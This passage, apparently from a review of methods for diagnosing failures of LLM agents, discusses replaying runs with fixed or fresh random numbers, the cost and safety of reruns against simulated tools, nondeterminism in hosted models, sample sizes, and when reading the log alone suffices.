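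Whether a rerun needs the original random numbers depends on the claim. An analyst needs them to find out what would have happened in this particular run if only one step had changed. Fresh random numbers are fine for estimating a success rate, as long as the reruns sample with the right probabilities. Reruns with the same seed share the same random numbers, so an analyst who counted five of them as five independent runs would be far too confident in the result.

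The final grade never changed in this experiment, because the program kept retrying until its calls succeeded. A language model might respond to a failed call by changing its plan, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment does show that at least one restored copy should be compared with the original run, not only with other restored copies.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of how faithfully earlier rerun methods, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, restored a run. Shen and colleagues came closer to measuring this by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and comparing the outputs and changed files after every step. They kept only the 70 of 94 runs that passed, so their findings may not apply to agents whose commands print unpredictable values.

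### What a rerun costs

Some actions can't be repeated safely. Rerunning the refund agent 50 times against a real payment system could issue 50 refunds, and any emails it sends can't be taken back. Shah therefore uses simulated tools, and Shen and colleagues cut their agents off from the network. The reliability of the result then depends on how closely the simulation matches the real system. Recorded tool results help while the agent makes the same calls as before, but changing a step often leads the agent to run a search that has no recorded result.

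Models that run on another company's servers also add variation. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same seed, none of four repeated calls gave the same answer, while all 34 repeated calls to a model on servers they controlled did. Four calls are a small sample, but Shah also points out that hosted models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. An analyst can therefore compare success rates for many commercial agents but can't replay one run exactly.

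Comparing rates takes many runs. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failure, about 55 of them to test the steps the models named. Testing one suspected cause can take fewer. An analyst needs about 90 runs with a change and 90 without it to detect reliably that the change raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. That many runs may be reasonable for a fault that affects thousands of customers, but not for every failed booking.

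### When reading the log is enough

The log is enough for finding out what happened, such as which cabin the airline agent requested. It is also enough when ordinary code connects two steps. If a program copies the date from the assistant's notes into the booking form, nobody needs an experiment to learn where the form's date came from. A rerun is also unnecessary for deciding whether to fix a tool that returns the wrong fare, because it needs fixing whether or not it caused a particular failure.

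A reader of the log can also run parts of the system without rerunning the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, in which a language model investigates failed software tasks by executing code, running tests and analysing error logs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its best version scored 0.833 against human labels, while the human annotators scored 0.929 with one another. Executing code helped only some of the models, and weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

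A developer could similarly use the judge's labels on the airline runs to decide which runs to inspect first. Rerunning is worthwhile when someone wants to claim that one event caused another, or has to choose between possible fixes. A developer can see within a minute from the travel assistant's log that "3/4" became "4 March". But the developer would have to add a confirmation question and run the assistant many times against a simulated airline to find out whether the question would prevent such bookings, and how often it would annoy customers whose dates were already right.
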